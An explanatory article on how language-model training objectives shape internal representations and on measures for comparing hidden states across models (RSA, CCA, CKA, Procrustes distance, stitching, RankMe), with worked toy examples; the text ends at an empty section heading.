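# How a language model's training objective shapes its internal representations, and how to measure the differences

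## Training objectives and internal representations

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a sentence, it outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To get from the text to those probabilities, the network computes long lists of numbers, called its internal representations. A training objective is the quantity that an optimiser increases or decreases by adjusting the network's weights.

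Developers train most language models on several objectives in turn. A model first learns to predict the next token of existing text, then to imitate chosen answers, to match people's preferences, or to earn reward for correct solutions. Two models trained on different objectives may perform a task equally well but represent it differently. A detector that reads one model's representations may therefore fail on another model whose answers look the same.

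### From hidden states to probabilities

The network turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector with information from the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer models with 768-number hidden states on a small artificial language.

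The last token's hidden state at the last layer has a special role. As Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, point out, it directly sets the next-token distribution, and it combines information from the whole text so far. Call it $h(x)$ for a text $x$. The model also stores one vector $u_v$ for each token $v$ in its vocabulary. The raw score of a token, its logit, is the dot product of the two vectors, and a normalising step turns the logits into probabilities:

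$$z_v = h(x)\cdot u_v, \qquad p(v\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w}}$$

The stored vectors make up the readout, which is one kind of output head. An output head is the final component that converts a hidden state into the model's output.

A hidden state of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space, so a thousand sentences with one hidden state each give a thousand points. Representational geometry is the pattern of distances and directions among those points. Sentences on the same topic may sit close together, or grammatical sentences may lie on one side and ungrammatical ones on the other. The points may spread out in many directions or mostly in a few, and Li and colleagues interpret the second pattern as compression into a lower-dimensional subspace.

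### The objectives in common notation

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a response with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that response. A loss is an objective that the optimiser lowers. For next-token prediction the loss is the cross-entropy over a corpus $D$ of texts $s$:

$$L_{\text{next}}=-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(s_t\mid s_{<t})$$

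The penalty grows as the model gives less probability to the token that came next. It is about 0.7 when that probability is one half and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) calls such a corpus passive data. Such data often contains a problem and its answer without the working in between.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps this loss and changes the text. The data are now prompts paired with chosen responses:

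$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Developers usually mask the prompt, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), so the loss includes only response tokens and the model isn't trained to predict what users will ask.

Corrective-feedback classification drops the prediction of tokens altogether. Each text $s$ comes with a label $c$, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and a new vector $w$ reads a verdict from the hidden state:

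$$L_{\text{label}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(s,c)\sim D}\big[c\log q(s)+(1-c)\log(1-q(s))\big],\qquad q(s)=\sigma(w\cdot h(s))$$

The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In Yang and colleagues' artificial-language models, the label indicates whether a sentence is grammatical.

For many tasks nobody can supply a correct label, but people can say which of two responses they prefer. A reward model learns from such pairs. It is a language model with a head that outputs one score, $r_\phi(x,y)$, usually from the hidden state of the final token, and its loss compares the preferred response $y^+$ with the rejected response $y^-$:

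$$L_{\text{RM}}=-\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+)-r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)$$

Only the difference counts; adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains a second model, the policy, to produce responses that score well:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

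The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the base model that this round of training starts from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs and skips the separate reward model:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

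Each scaled log-ratio serves as an implicit reward. The loss again depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, provided the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor.

A policy gradient handles rewards that come with no target answer. The model samples a response, something scores it, and the update makes the tokens of that response more or less likely:

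$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[A(x,y)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The advantage $A$ measures how much better the response was than expected. In REINFORCE, the basic version, the advantage is the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward. The baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their expected direction.

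*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a variant called GRPO. The model samples a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. When rewards can be checked automatically (RLVR), they can be simple. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. If one answer in a group of four is correct, it gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. If all four are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal. GRPO also clips its updates to limit how far one batch of samples can move the policy, and usually adds a KL penalty.

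Policy gradients are on-policy: the training outputs come from the current model. Next-token prediction on a corpus and SFT on other people's answers are off-policy, because the outputs come from somewhere else. (Implementations often take a few steps on one batch of samples, so "current" can mean a few updates old.)

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning use text from different sources, but their gradients have similar forms. *DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of SFT, DPO and GRPO in terms of the gradient of each token's log-probability, multiplied by a coefficient. For SFT the coefficient is always 1. For GRPO it depends on the advantage and can be negative. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites SFT as a policy gradient whose reward is one divided by the target's probability if the sampled response exactly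 matches the target, and zero otherwise. If the model gives the target a probability of one in a million, the reward for a match is a million, but on average only one sample in a million matches.

The identity is correct, but in practice SFT can raise the probability of answers that a policy gradient cannot reinforce because the model would never sample them during training.

### One judgement, three losses

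"Human feedback" therefore covers several training objectives. For example, a person may judge one solution to a problem correct and another wrong. A developer can store this judgement as two labels and train a classifier on them. The developer can also store it as a preference pair, with the correct solution as $y^+$. Lambert notes that a reward model trained on such pairs still has the pairwise loss, even though the pairs are based on correctness. Or the developer can give the policy a reward of 1 whenever it produces a solution that the person accepts.

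Yang and colleagues trained two models on grammaticality judgments. One received the correct judgment as a label under cross-entropy, and a control model received it as a reward under a policy gradient. They count only the second as reinforcement learning, because a label specifies the desired response, whereas a reward only grades the response the model gave. When there are only two possible answers, a label provides little more information than a reward, since ruling out one answer identifies the other. It provides far more when the response is a page of mathematics.

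### Identical outputs from different hidden states

Two models that give the same probabilities on every input need not have similar internal representations. A toy case shows why, using three models that answer yes-or-no questions in English and in French and have only two numbers per hidden state.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| English question, answer yes | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 3) |
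| French question, answer yes | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −3) |
| English question, answer no | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, 3) |
| French question, answer no | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −3) |
| Readout vector for "yes" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Readout vector for "no" | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

All three models give the right answer a logit of 1 and the wrong answer a logit of −1, so the right answer has a probability of 0.88. Rotating model A's hidden states and readout together by 90 degrees produces model B. This rotation changes every coordinate but preserves all distances, so A and B differ only in their choice of axes.

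The second number in model C's hidden state encodes the language of the question, but the readout multiplies that number by zero. Two "yes" questions in different languages are 6 apart in C, while a "yes" and a "no" question in the same language are only 2 apart, so C separates questions more by language than by answer. The language can be recovered from C's hidden states but not from A's, and no test of the outputs would reveal this difference.

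In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved the general version. If two next-token predictors have the same output distributions, the parts of their last hidden states that affect the output match up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can change distances, because it can stretch the space unevenly as well as rotate it. The parts that the readout ignores need not match. Earlier theorems proved a linear match for the whole hidden state by assuming diversity, meaning that the hidden states and the differences between readout vectors each span the full space. Models A and C both violate this assumption.

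Real models' outputs never agree exactly, and approximate agreement guarantees less about how similar their representations are. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models with a small KL divergence between their outputs but highly dissimilar representations, related by a non-linear transformation. All these results concern what can happen, and experiments are needed to determine which of the many possible hidden states a given objective actually produces.

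### What changes along with the loss

Experiments have a difficulty of their own, because developers seldom change the loss and nothing else.

| Objective | One training example | Usual source of the outputs | Output head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Running text | Existing documents | Token logits |
| SFT | Prompt and chosen response | People or another model | Token logits |
| Corrective-feedback classification | Text and a right-or-wrong label | A fixed dataset | Classifier |
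| Reward model | Prompt and two ranked responses | One or more language models | Single score |
| DPO | Prompt and two ranked responses | The base model or other models | Token logits |
| Policy gradient | Prompt and a reward | The current model | Usually token logits |

Differences in training data are the most obvious confound when comparing objectives. Yang and colleagues trained their prediction model only on grammatical sentences, because it had to learn to generate them, while their classifier also needed ungrammatical ones. The prediction model might therefore represent an ungrammatical sentence differently just because its training data contained none. The researchers added a control trained on as many items as the classifier, but these were all grammatical too, and they say their comparisons do not isolate the objective. The data differ even more between objectives in full-scale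 training. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models from the institute Ai2, was trained with SFT on about a million examples, then on about a million preference pairs, then with RLVR on about 10,000 prompts.

The source of the training outputs can matter even when the loss is unchanged. *DeepSeekMath* compares two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on sampled solutions with correct answers. One samples from the initial SFT model throughout, and the other samples on-policy, from the current model. They performed about equally well early in training, but the on-policy version was later clearly more accurate on two mathematics benchmarks. GRPO did better still, although it changed both the gradient coefficient and the source of the reward. These results concern accuracy, not hidden states, but an effect of the sampling source could easily be mistaken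 for an effect of "reinforcement learning".

Changing the output head is a smaller intervention, but it directly affects the hidden states. The last hidden state has to separate many possible continuations if the head predicts over a whole vocabulary, but only two classes if the head is a binary classifier. In the models of Yang and colleagues, the classification head added only 1,536 weights to a network of 15 million, yet it determined which part of the last hidden state the loss could act on.

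Optimiser settings often differ greatly too. The peak learning rate for OLMo 2, another open model family, fell thirtyfold, from $3\times10^{-4}$ in pretraining to $1\times10^{-5}$ in SFT, and the SFT batches were much smaller. *DeepSeekMath* reports a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ for the reward model and $1\times10^{-6}$ for the GRPO policy, which was also trained with a KL penalty. If a policy stays close to its base model under these conditions, the small steps and the penalty may be the cause, rather than anything about reward.

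Finally, next-token prediction usually starts from random weights, while reward training almost always starts from a model already trained on next-token prediction. Han and colleagues consider it infeasible to explore a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens by reward alone, and propose starting with small synthetic languages. A large reward-trained model therefore gets most of its representations from next-token prediction.

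A fair test of whether the loss itself changes a model's internal representations would compare models of similar ability, keeping the starting weights, prompts, training outputs, head and optimiser the same and varying only the loss. The loss can't always be fully separated from the training outputs, since a policy gradient needs samples from the current model, but SFT can at least train on those same samples. Two runs with the same loss and different random seeds also end up with somewhat different hidden states, so changing the loss has to make a larger difference than changing the seed.

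## How to measure similarity between two models' representations

To test whether changing the loss moves the hidden states more than changing the seed does, a researcher needs to measure how different two sets of hidden states are. The usual methods all start the same way. The researcher runs both models on the same $N$ texts and saves one hidden state per text from a chosen layer of each model. These hidden states are the rows of a matrix $X$ for the first model and a matrix $Y$ for the second.

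Row 5 of $X$ and row 5 of $Y$ come from the same text, but the columns don't correspond, because the fifth number in one model's hidden states generally has nothing to do with the fifth in the other's. Subtracting $Y$ from $X$ would mostly measure the arbitrary order of the numbers.

A useful measure therefore has to disregard some changes. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list the changes that researchers most often treat as harmless:

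- reordering the columns
- rotating or reflecting the whole set of points
- multiplying every number by the same constant
- shifting every point by the same vector
- applying an invertible linear map, which can stretch some directions more than others

A measure is invariant to a change if making that change to one model's hidden states doesn't affect the score. The survey covers more than thirty measures, and much of the disagreement between them arises because they are invariant to different changes.

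### Four sentences in two models

A small example shows the disagreement. It uses four sentences, each either grammatical or ungrammatical and either short or long. The two models are unrelated to those in the English and French example above.

| Sentence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical, short | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Grammatical, long | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Ungrammatical, short | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
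| Ungrammatical, long | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |

In both models, the first number encodes grammaticality, so the readout vector (1, 0) classifies all four sentences correctly. Only model A encodes length.

Every column in the table averages to zero. The columns of real hidden states rarely do, so most of the methods below begin by centring the data, which means subtracting each column's mean. After centring, adding a constant to a column doesn't change the score.

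### Distance tables: RDMs and RSA

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids the problem of mismatched columns by comparing distances. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed it for neuroscience in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), because the units of a computer model have no known counterparts among recorded brain cells or brain-scan voxels.

In representational similarity analysis, the researcher computes the distance between every pair of hidden states within each model, records each model's distances in a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), and correlates the two tables. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili et al., 2014) explains that an RDM captures which distinctions between inputs a representation emphasises and which it plays down.

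Four sentences make six pairs. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the entries are:

| The two sentences differ in | Number of pairs | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Grammaticality only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2.83 | 2 |

The average distance is 2.276 in A and 1.333 in B. Relative to these averages, the three kinds of pair score −0.276, −0.276 and 0.552 in A, and −1.333, 0.667 and 0.667 in B. The Pearson correlation is the sum of the products, divided by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

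$$r=\frac{2\,(0.368-0.184+0.368)}{\sqrt{0.915\times 5.333}}=\frac{1.104}{2.209}=0.50$$

With these choices, RSA is invariant to rotation, reflection, shifts and uniform scaling, but other choices give other invariances. Klabunde and colleagues report that the original version measured the similarity of two activity patterns by their Pearson correlation, then compared the tables by Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the entries. This version isn't invariant to rotation, because Pearson correlation subtracts each pattern's average across units, and a rotation changes that average. Two papers that both report "RSA" may therefore have measured different things.

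### Matched directions: CCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for directions that the two models share. It takes a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$, and chooses the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the texts. It then repeats the search, requiring each new sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same model:

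$$\rho_i=\max_{a_i,\,b_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa_i,\;Yb_i),\qquad \text{mean CCA}=\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\rho_i$$

Here $D$ is the number of columns in the narrower model. In the example, the first pair of directions is grammaticality in both models, so $\rho_1=1$. Model B has no second direction because its second column is constant. The mean correlation is 1 if we drop that column, or 0.5 if we keep it and count the missing correlation as zero.

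CCA is invariant to any invertible linear map, so stretching A's length axis a thousandfold would leave every correlation unchanged. This invariance is appropriate for some questions. For example, if two models have identical outputs and Marconato and colleagues' theorem applies, CCA would score the parts of their last hidden states that affect the output as identical, whereas a distance-based measure might not.

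*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that a measure invariant to invertible linear maps gives the same score to every representation whose hidden states have at least as many independent directions as there are texts. When $N$ texts lie in $N$ independent directions, a linear map can move them to any positions, so it can turn any such representation into any other. Comparing hidden states of 4,096 numbers therefore requires far more than 4,096 inputs. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) easily met this requirement when it compared models trained on three objectives, using over 100,000 tokens for hidden states of 512 numbers.

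Plain CCA also counts a barely used direction as heavily as a dominant one. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, introduced projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) to separate signal from noise. It replaces the plain mean with a weighted one:

$$\text{PWCCA}=\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i,\qquad \alpha_i\propto\sum_j\big|\langle h_i,\,x_j\rangle\big|$$

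The vector $h_i$ is the $i$-th matched sum, $Xa_i$, scaled to length 1, and $x_j$ is the $j$-th original column of $X$. A direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of what the original columns contain. The weights add up to 1.

All the weights come from one of the two models, so the score depends on which one. In model A, grammaticality has values (½, ½, −½, −½) after scaling. Its dot products with A's two columns are 2 and 0, which add up to 2. Length also gets 2, so each direction has a weight of one half:

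$$\text{PWCCA from A}=\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 0=0.5,\qquad \text{PWCCA from B}=1\cdot 1+0\cdot 0=1$$

Everything in model B's hidden states is also in model A's, but only half of what is in A's is also in B's. Linear regression gives the same proportions, with A's hidden states predicting all of the variance in B's and B's predicting half of the variance in A's.

PWCCA is still invariant to shifts and uniform scaling, but no longer to general linear maps or even rotations, because the sum of absolute values in its weights depends on the axes.

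### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also starts from a table of pairs, but its entries are similarities instead of distances. After centring, the researcher computes the dot product of every pair of hidden states within each model. This gives two $N\times N$ tables, $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$. For models A and B, with the sentences in the order listed above, they are:

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&-2\\0&2&-2&0\\0&-2&2&0\\-2&0&0&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&1&1\\-1&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

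CKA treats each table as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}=\frac{16}{\sqrt{32}\times\sqrt{16}}=\frac{16}{22.63}=0.71$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly scaling a representation doesn't change the score, but stretching it unevenly can. The "kernel" in the name is the function that scores each pair, and the dot product is the linear kernel. Other kernels can be used, but researchers nearly always use the linear one, according to *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025). Kornblith and colleagues tried a kernel that emphasises small distances and found similar results in most of their experiments.

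Linear CKA is closely related to RSA. Centred dot products can be calculated from squared Euclidean distances, and vice versa, so the two methods start from the same information but process it differently. RSA with a Pearson correlation subtracts one overall average from the distances, while CKA centres every row and column and keeps the diagonal, so the same four sentences can score 0.50 on one measure and 0.71 on the other. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that linear CKA is equivalent, under certain conditions, to an RSA that first "whitens" the RDMs to correct for dependence between their entries.

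The link to CCA explains what CKA emphasises. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the principal directions of the two models, written as unit-length lists of values across the texts, and let $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ be proportional to the variance along them. Kornblith and colleagues show that

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

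Without the variances, the numerator would be the sum of the squared canonical correlations, so CKA is a kind of CCA in which high-variance directions count more. Suppose model A encoded length at ±0.5 instead of ±1. The canonical correlations wouldn't change, and a readout could still recover length perfectly, but CKA with model B would rise from 0.71 to $16/(\sqrt{17}\times 4)=0.97$.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that this weighting is desirable. Gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions, so a stretch would change how training proceeds even if the next layer could undo it. In the linear case, a rotation would make no difference. They add that networks trained from different seeds tend to have similar high-variance directions. (The first argument fits plain gradient descent better than Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Adam sets a separate step size for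 each weight, so its updates do depend on the axes.)

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" (Kornblith et al., 2019) tested the measures on ten image-recognition networks with the same architecture, trained from different seeds. The test used each measure to find which layer of one network corresponded to a given layer of another. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and PWCCA 11.1%, which is about what guessing would achieve. This is strong evidence for CKA in convolutional networks but weaker evidence for language models. When the paper repeated the test on Transformers, the architecture that most language models use, all the measures did better than chance and CKA had no clear lead.

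Fine-tuning experiments give some idea of the CKA values that occur in practice. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained small Transformers on Wikipedia text and then fine-tuned them to answer questions about who did what to whom. CKA between the original and fine-tuned models fell to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deeper layers. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model with its supervised fine-tuned version and found CKA above 0.98 in most layers and about 0.94 in the last. The two studies used different models, tasks and inputs, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

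Some newer variants look only at close neighbours. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula for one of them, CKNNA, which keeps a pair of texts only if each is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours in both models:

$$\text{CKNNA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\bar K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\bar L_{ij}^2}}$$

The bars denote centred tables, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 for the pairs CKNNA keeps and 0 for the rest. If two models group texts into the same small clusters but arrange the clusters differently, CKNNA could be high while ordinary CKA is low.

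### Procrustes distance

The Procrustes distance compares the two sets of points directly. After centring, it rotates or reflects one set to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measures the distance that remains:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\|X-YQ\|_F=\sqrt{\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^\top Y\|_*}$$

Here $Q$ ranges over all rotations and reflections. The squared norm $\|X\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries, and $\|X^\top Y\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $X^\top Y$. For models A and B the three terms are 8, 4 and 4:

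$$d=\sqrt{8+4-2\times 4}=2$$

The best rotation here is no rotation. Each of B's four points lies at distance 1 from its partner in A, so the overall distance is $\sqrt{1+1+1+1}=2$.

This distance depends on overall scale, as *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) points out. Doubling all of B's numbers would raise it to 2.83. The angular version divides by the size of both sets of points and so avoids the problem:

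$$\theta=\arccos\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}=\arccos\frac{4}{\sqrt 8\times 2}=45^\circ$$

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) proved that both versions are true distances in the mathematical sense. They satisfy the triangle inequality, which means the distance from one model to another is never more than the total distance through a third. Measures based on CCA, RSA and CKA can violate it. A third model that keeps only length, at (0, ±1), gives an example when $1-\text{CKA}$ is used as a distance, as in *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment*. Model A is 0.29 from model B and 0.29 from the length-only model, but B and the length-only model are 1 apart, which is more than the 0.58 total through A. For the same pairs, the angular Procrustes distances are 45°, 45° and 90°, which satisfy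 the inequality.

Some similarity measures, including CKA, do not satisfy the triangle inequality, so two models that are both close to a third may be very different from each other. This is a problem when a researcher clusters many checkpoints by similarity, but it matters little when comparing a single pair of models. Williams and colleagues show that a small change often fixes an existing measure. For CKA, converting the cosine to an angle is enough.

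Procrustes distance is also related to what a linear readout can extract. Suppose we train a linear readout for the same task on each model's hidden states, measure how much the two readouts' predictions differ, and average that difference over many tasks. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that this average bounds the Procrustes distance from above and below, once the representations have been suitably normalised. An average over tasks would combine models A and B's complete agreement on grammaticality with their complete lack of agreement on length.

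Allowing any rotation is the wrong choice for questions about single neurons, because a rotation can spread what one neuron encodes over hundreds of others without changing the Procrustes distance. Khosla and Williams's *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) matches individual neurons instead, and splits a neuron's match among several when the two models have different widths. Crosscoders compare the models feature by feature.

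### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether one model can use another model's hidden states. The researcher takes the early layers of one model, which turn a text $s$ into a hidden state $f_1(s)$, and the later layers of the other, $g_2$, which turn a hidden state into an output. A small trainable layer, often a single matrix $W$, connects them:

$$\text{output}(s)=g_2\big(W f_1(s)\big)$$

Training updates only $W$, and both models stay frozen. The score is how much worse the combined model performs than the second model does alone. Since $W$ can undo any invertible linear map, stitching has the same invariance as CCA. Klabunde and colleagues class stitching as a functional measure because it compares outputs, and note that it requires labelled data and access to the models' internals.

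A stitching score applies only to a particular task and direction. Suppose the later layers of A and B only classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Stitching then works perfectly in both directions, because $W$ can delete the length coordinate going from A to B and leave the hidden states unchanged going from B to A. If A's later layers also had to output length, stitching from A to B would still work, but stitching from B to A would give only 50% accuracy on length, because no matrix can restore information that B has discarded.

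CKA or Procrustes distance would detect A's extra information about length even if no later layer used it, while stitching detects it only if the receiving model depends on it. Stitching is therefore more relevant to whether a detector built for one model will work on another.

### The shape of a single representation

RankMe and the eigenvalue decay exponent each describe how variance is spread over directions in a single set of hidden states. A researcher can compute either measure separately for two models and compare the values.

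Li and colleagues take the last-token hidden state of each of $M$ texts, centre the resulting matrix $F$, and compute its covariance matrix $\frac1M F^\top F$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ of this matrix are the variances along the principal directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares $p_i$ that add up to 1. RankMe, or effective rank, is the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

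$$\text{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

If $k$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, RankMe is exactly $k$. Model A's eigenvalues are 1 and 1, and model B's are 1 and 0:

$$\text{A: }\exp\big(-2\times\tfrac12\ln\tfrac12\big)=\exp(0.693)=2,\qquad \text{B: }\exp(0)=1$$

The name comes from *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), which uses a slightly different formula. It computes the shares from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues, so weak directions count for more. If A encoded length at ±0.5, Li and colleagues' formula would give 1.65 and the *RankMe* formula would give 1.89. Numbers from papers that use different versions are therefore not comparable.

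Garrido and colleagues used RankMe to predict, without labelled data, how useful an image model's representations would be. Among 110 models trained with five methods, those with a higher RankMe generally did better at classification than others trained with the same method. They warn against using it to compare different methods, because performance also depends on things other than rank. Different training objectives are different methods in this sense, so a higher RankMe after SFT than after reinforcement learning would show a real difference in spread, but not that either representation was better.

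RankMe doesn't measure which directions a model uses, either. The length-only model and model B both have a RankMe of 1, yet they share no information and their CKA is 0.

The second description relies on a regularity in real language models: their eigenvalues fall roughly as a power of their position in the list.

$$\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$$

Li and colleagues write the decay exponent $\alpha$ as $\alpha_{\text{ReQ}}$. At $\alpha=1$, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and at $\alpha=2$ it has a hundredth. When $\alpha$ is large, a few directions hold most of the variance, so RankMe is low. For 768-dimensional hidden states whose variances follow the power law exactly, RankMe is about 152 at $\alpha=1$ and about 5 at $\alpha=2$. The toy models are too small for a meaningful fit. A's two equal eigenvalues would give $\alpha=0$, and B's zero eigenvalue rules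 out a power law.

Both descriptions are invariant to rotation and uniform scaling, and centring removes shifts. Neither measures how important a direction is to the model's task. When Li and colleagues removed the ten highest-variance directions from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, its accuracy on science questions fell only from 0.970 to 0.966. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 0.155.

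### Different widths, different tokenisers

A model's width is the number of values in each hidden state. Most of the measures can compare models of different widths, though some need an adjustment.

| Measure | Question | Result for A and B | Can the widths differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Are the same pairs of texts close together in both models? | 0.50 | Yes |
| Mean CCA | Do the models share directions, however small? | 1 or 0.5 | Yes, given many more inputs than dimensions |
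| PWCCA | How much of one model's representation is also in the other? | 0.5 from A, 1 from B | Yes, given many more inputs than dimensions |
| Linear CKA | Do the high-variance directions arrange the texts alike? | 0.71 | Yes |
| Procrustes distance | How far apart are the points after the best rotation? | 2, or 45° | Yes, after padding |
| Stitching | Can one model's later layers use the other's hidden states? | No loss on grammaticality | Yes, with a rectangular $W$ |
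| RankMe | How many directions does the variance occupy in effect? | 2 against 1 | Yes, but its maximum depends on width |
| Decay exponent | How quickly does the variance fall off? | 0 against no fit | Yes |

To compute Procrustes distance between matrices of different widths, Williams and colleagues either add columns of zeros to the narrower matrix or reduce both matrices to the same number of principal components. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) explains that padding is safe because columns of zeros don't change the distances between points.

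The decay exponent is a safer choice than RankMe for comparing a small model with a large one, because RankMe depends on width. RankMe can't exceed the width, or the number of texts if that is smaller. A power law with $\alpha=1$ gives a RankMe of about 152 at width 768 but about 431 at width 4,096, although the variance falls off at the same rate.

Two models may also use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. One might split a sentence into nine tokens and the other into twelve. If each row of $X$ and $Y$ stands for a token, the rows no longer match, and every measure that compares two models depends on matching rows.

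Researchers usually record one vector per text. Li and colleagues take the last token's hidden state, while Zhao and colleagues average the hidden states of all the tokens when they compute CKA. These are different quantities, since an average includes states from the whole text and can hide a change at a single position. For a finer comparison, researchers can average the hidden states within each word to get one vector per word.

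Stitching is harder to adapt to models with different tokenisers. The later layers of a language model take a sequence with one vector for each of the model's own tokens, and a matrix $W$ can change the width of the vectors but not their number. Stitching such models is straightforward only when the receiving part takes a single vector, as a sentence classifier does.

A base model and its fine-tuned versions normally have the same width and tokeniser, so neither problem usually arises. Their columns also correspond, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so their hidden states can be meaningfully compared directly. Zhao and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each text's hidden state in the base model and in the SFT model. They also measured the distance between the two models' average hidden states, a shift that CKA removes by centring. Other direct measures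 track how far the principal components or the weights have moved. Such comparisons mean little between models trained from different seeds. For example, if a second model's hidden states were A's rotated by 90 degrees, every cosine similarity would be 0, but CKA would be 1.

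## What can make a similarity score misleading

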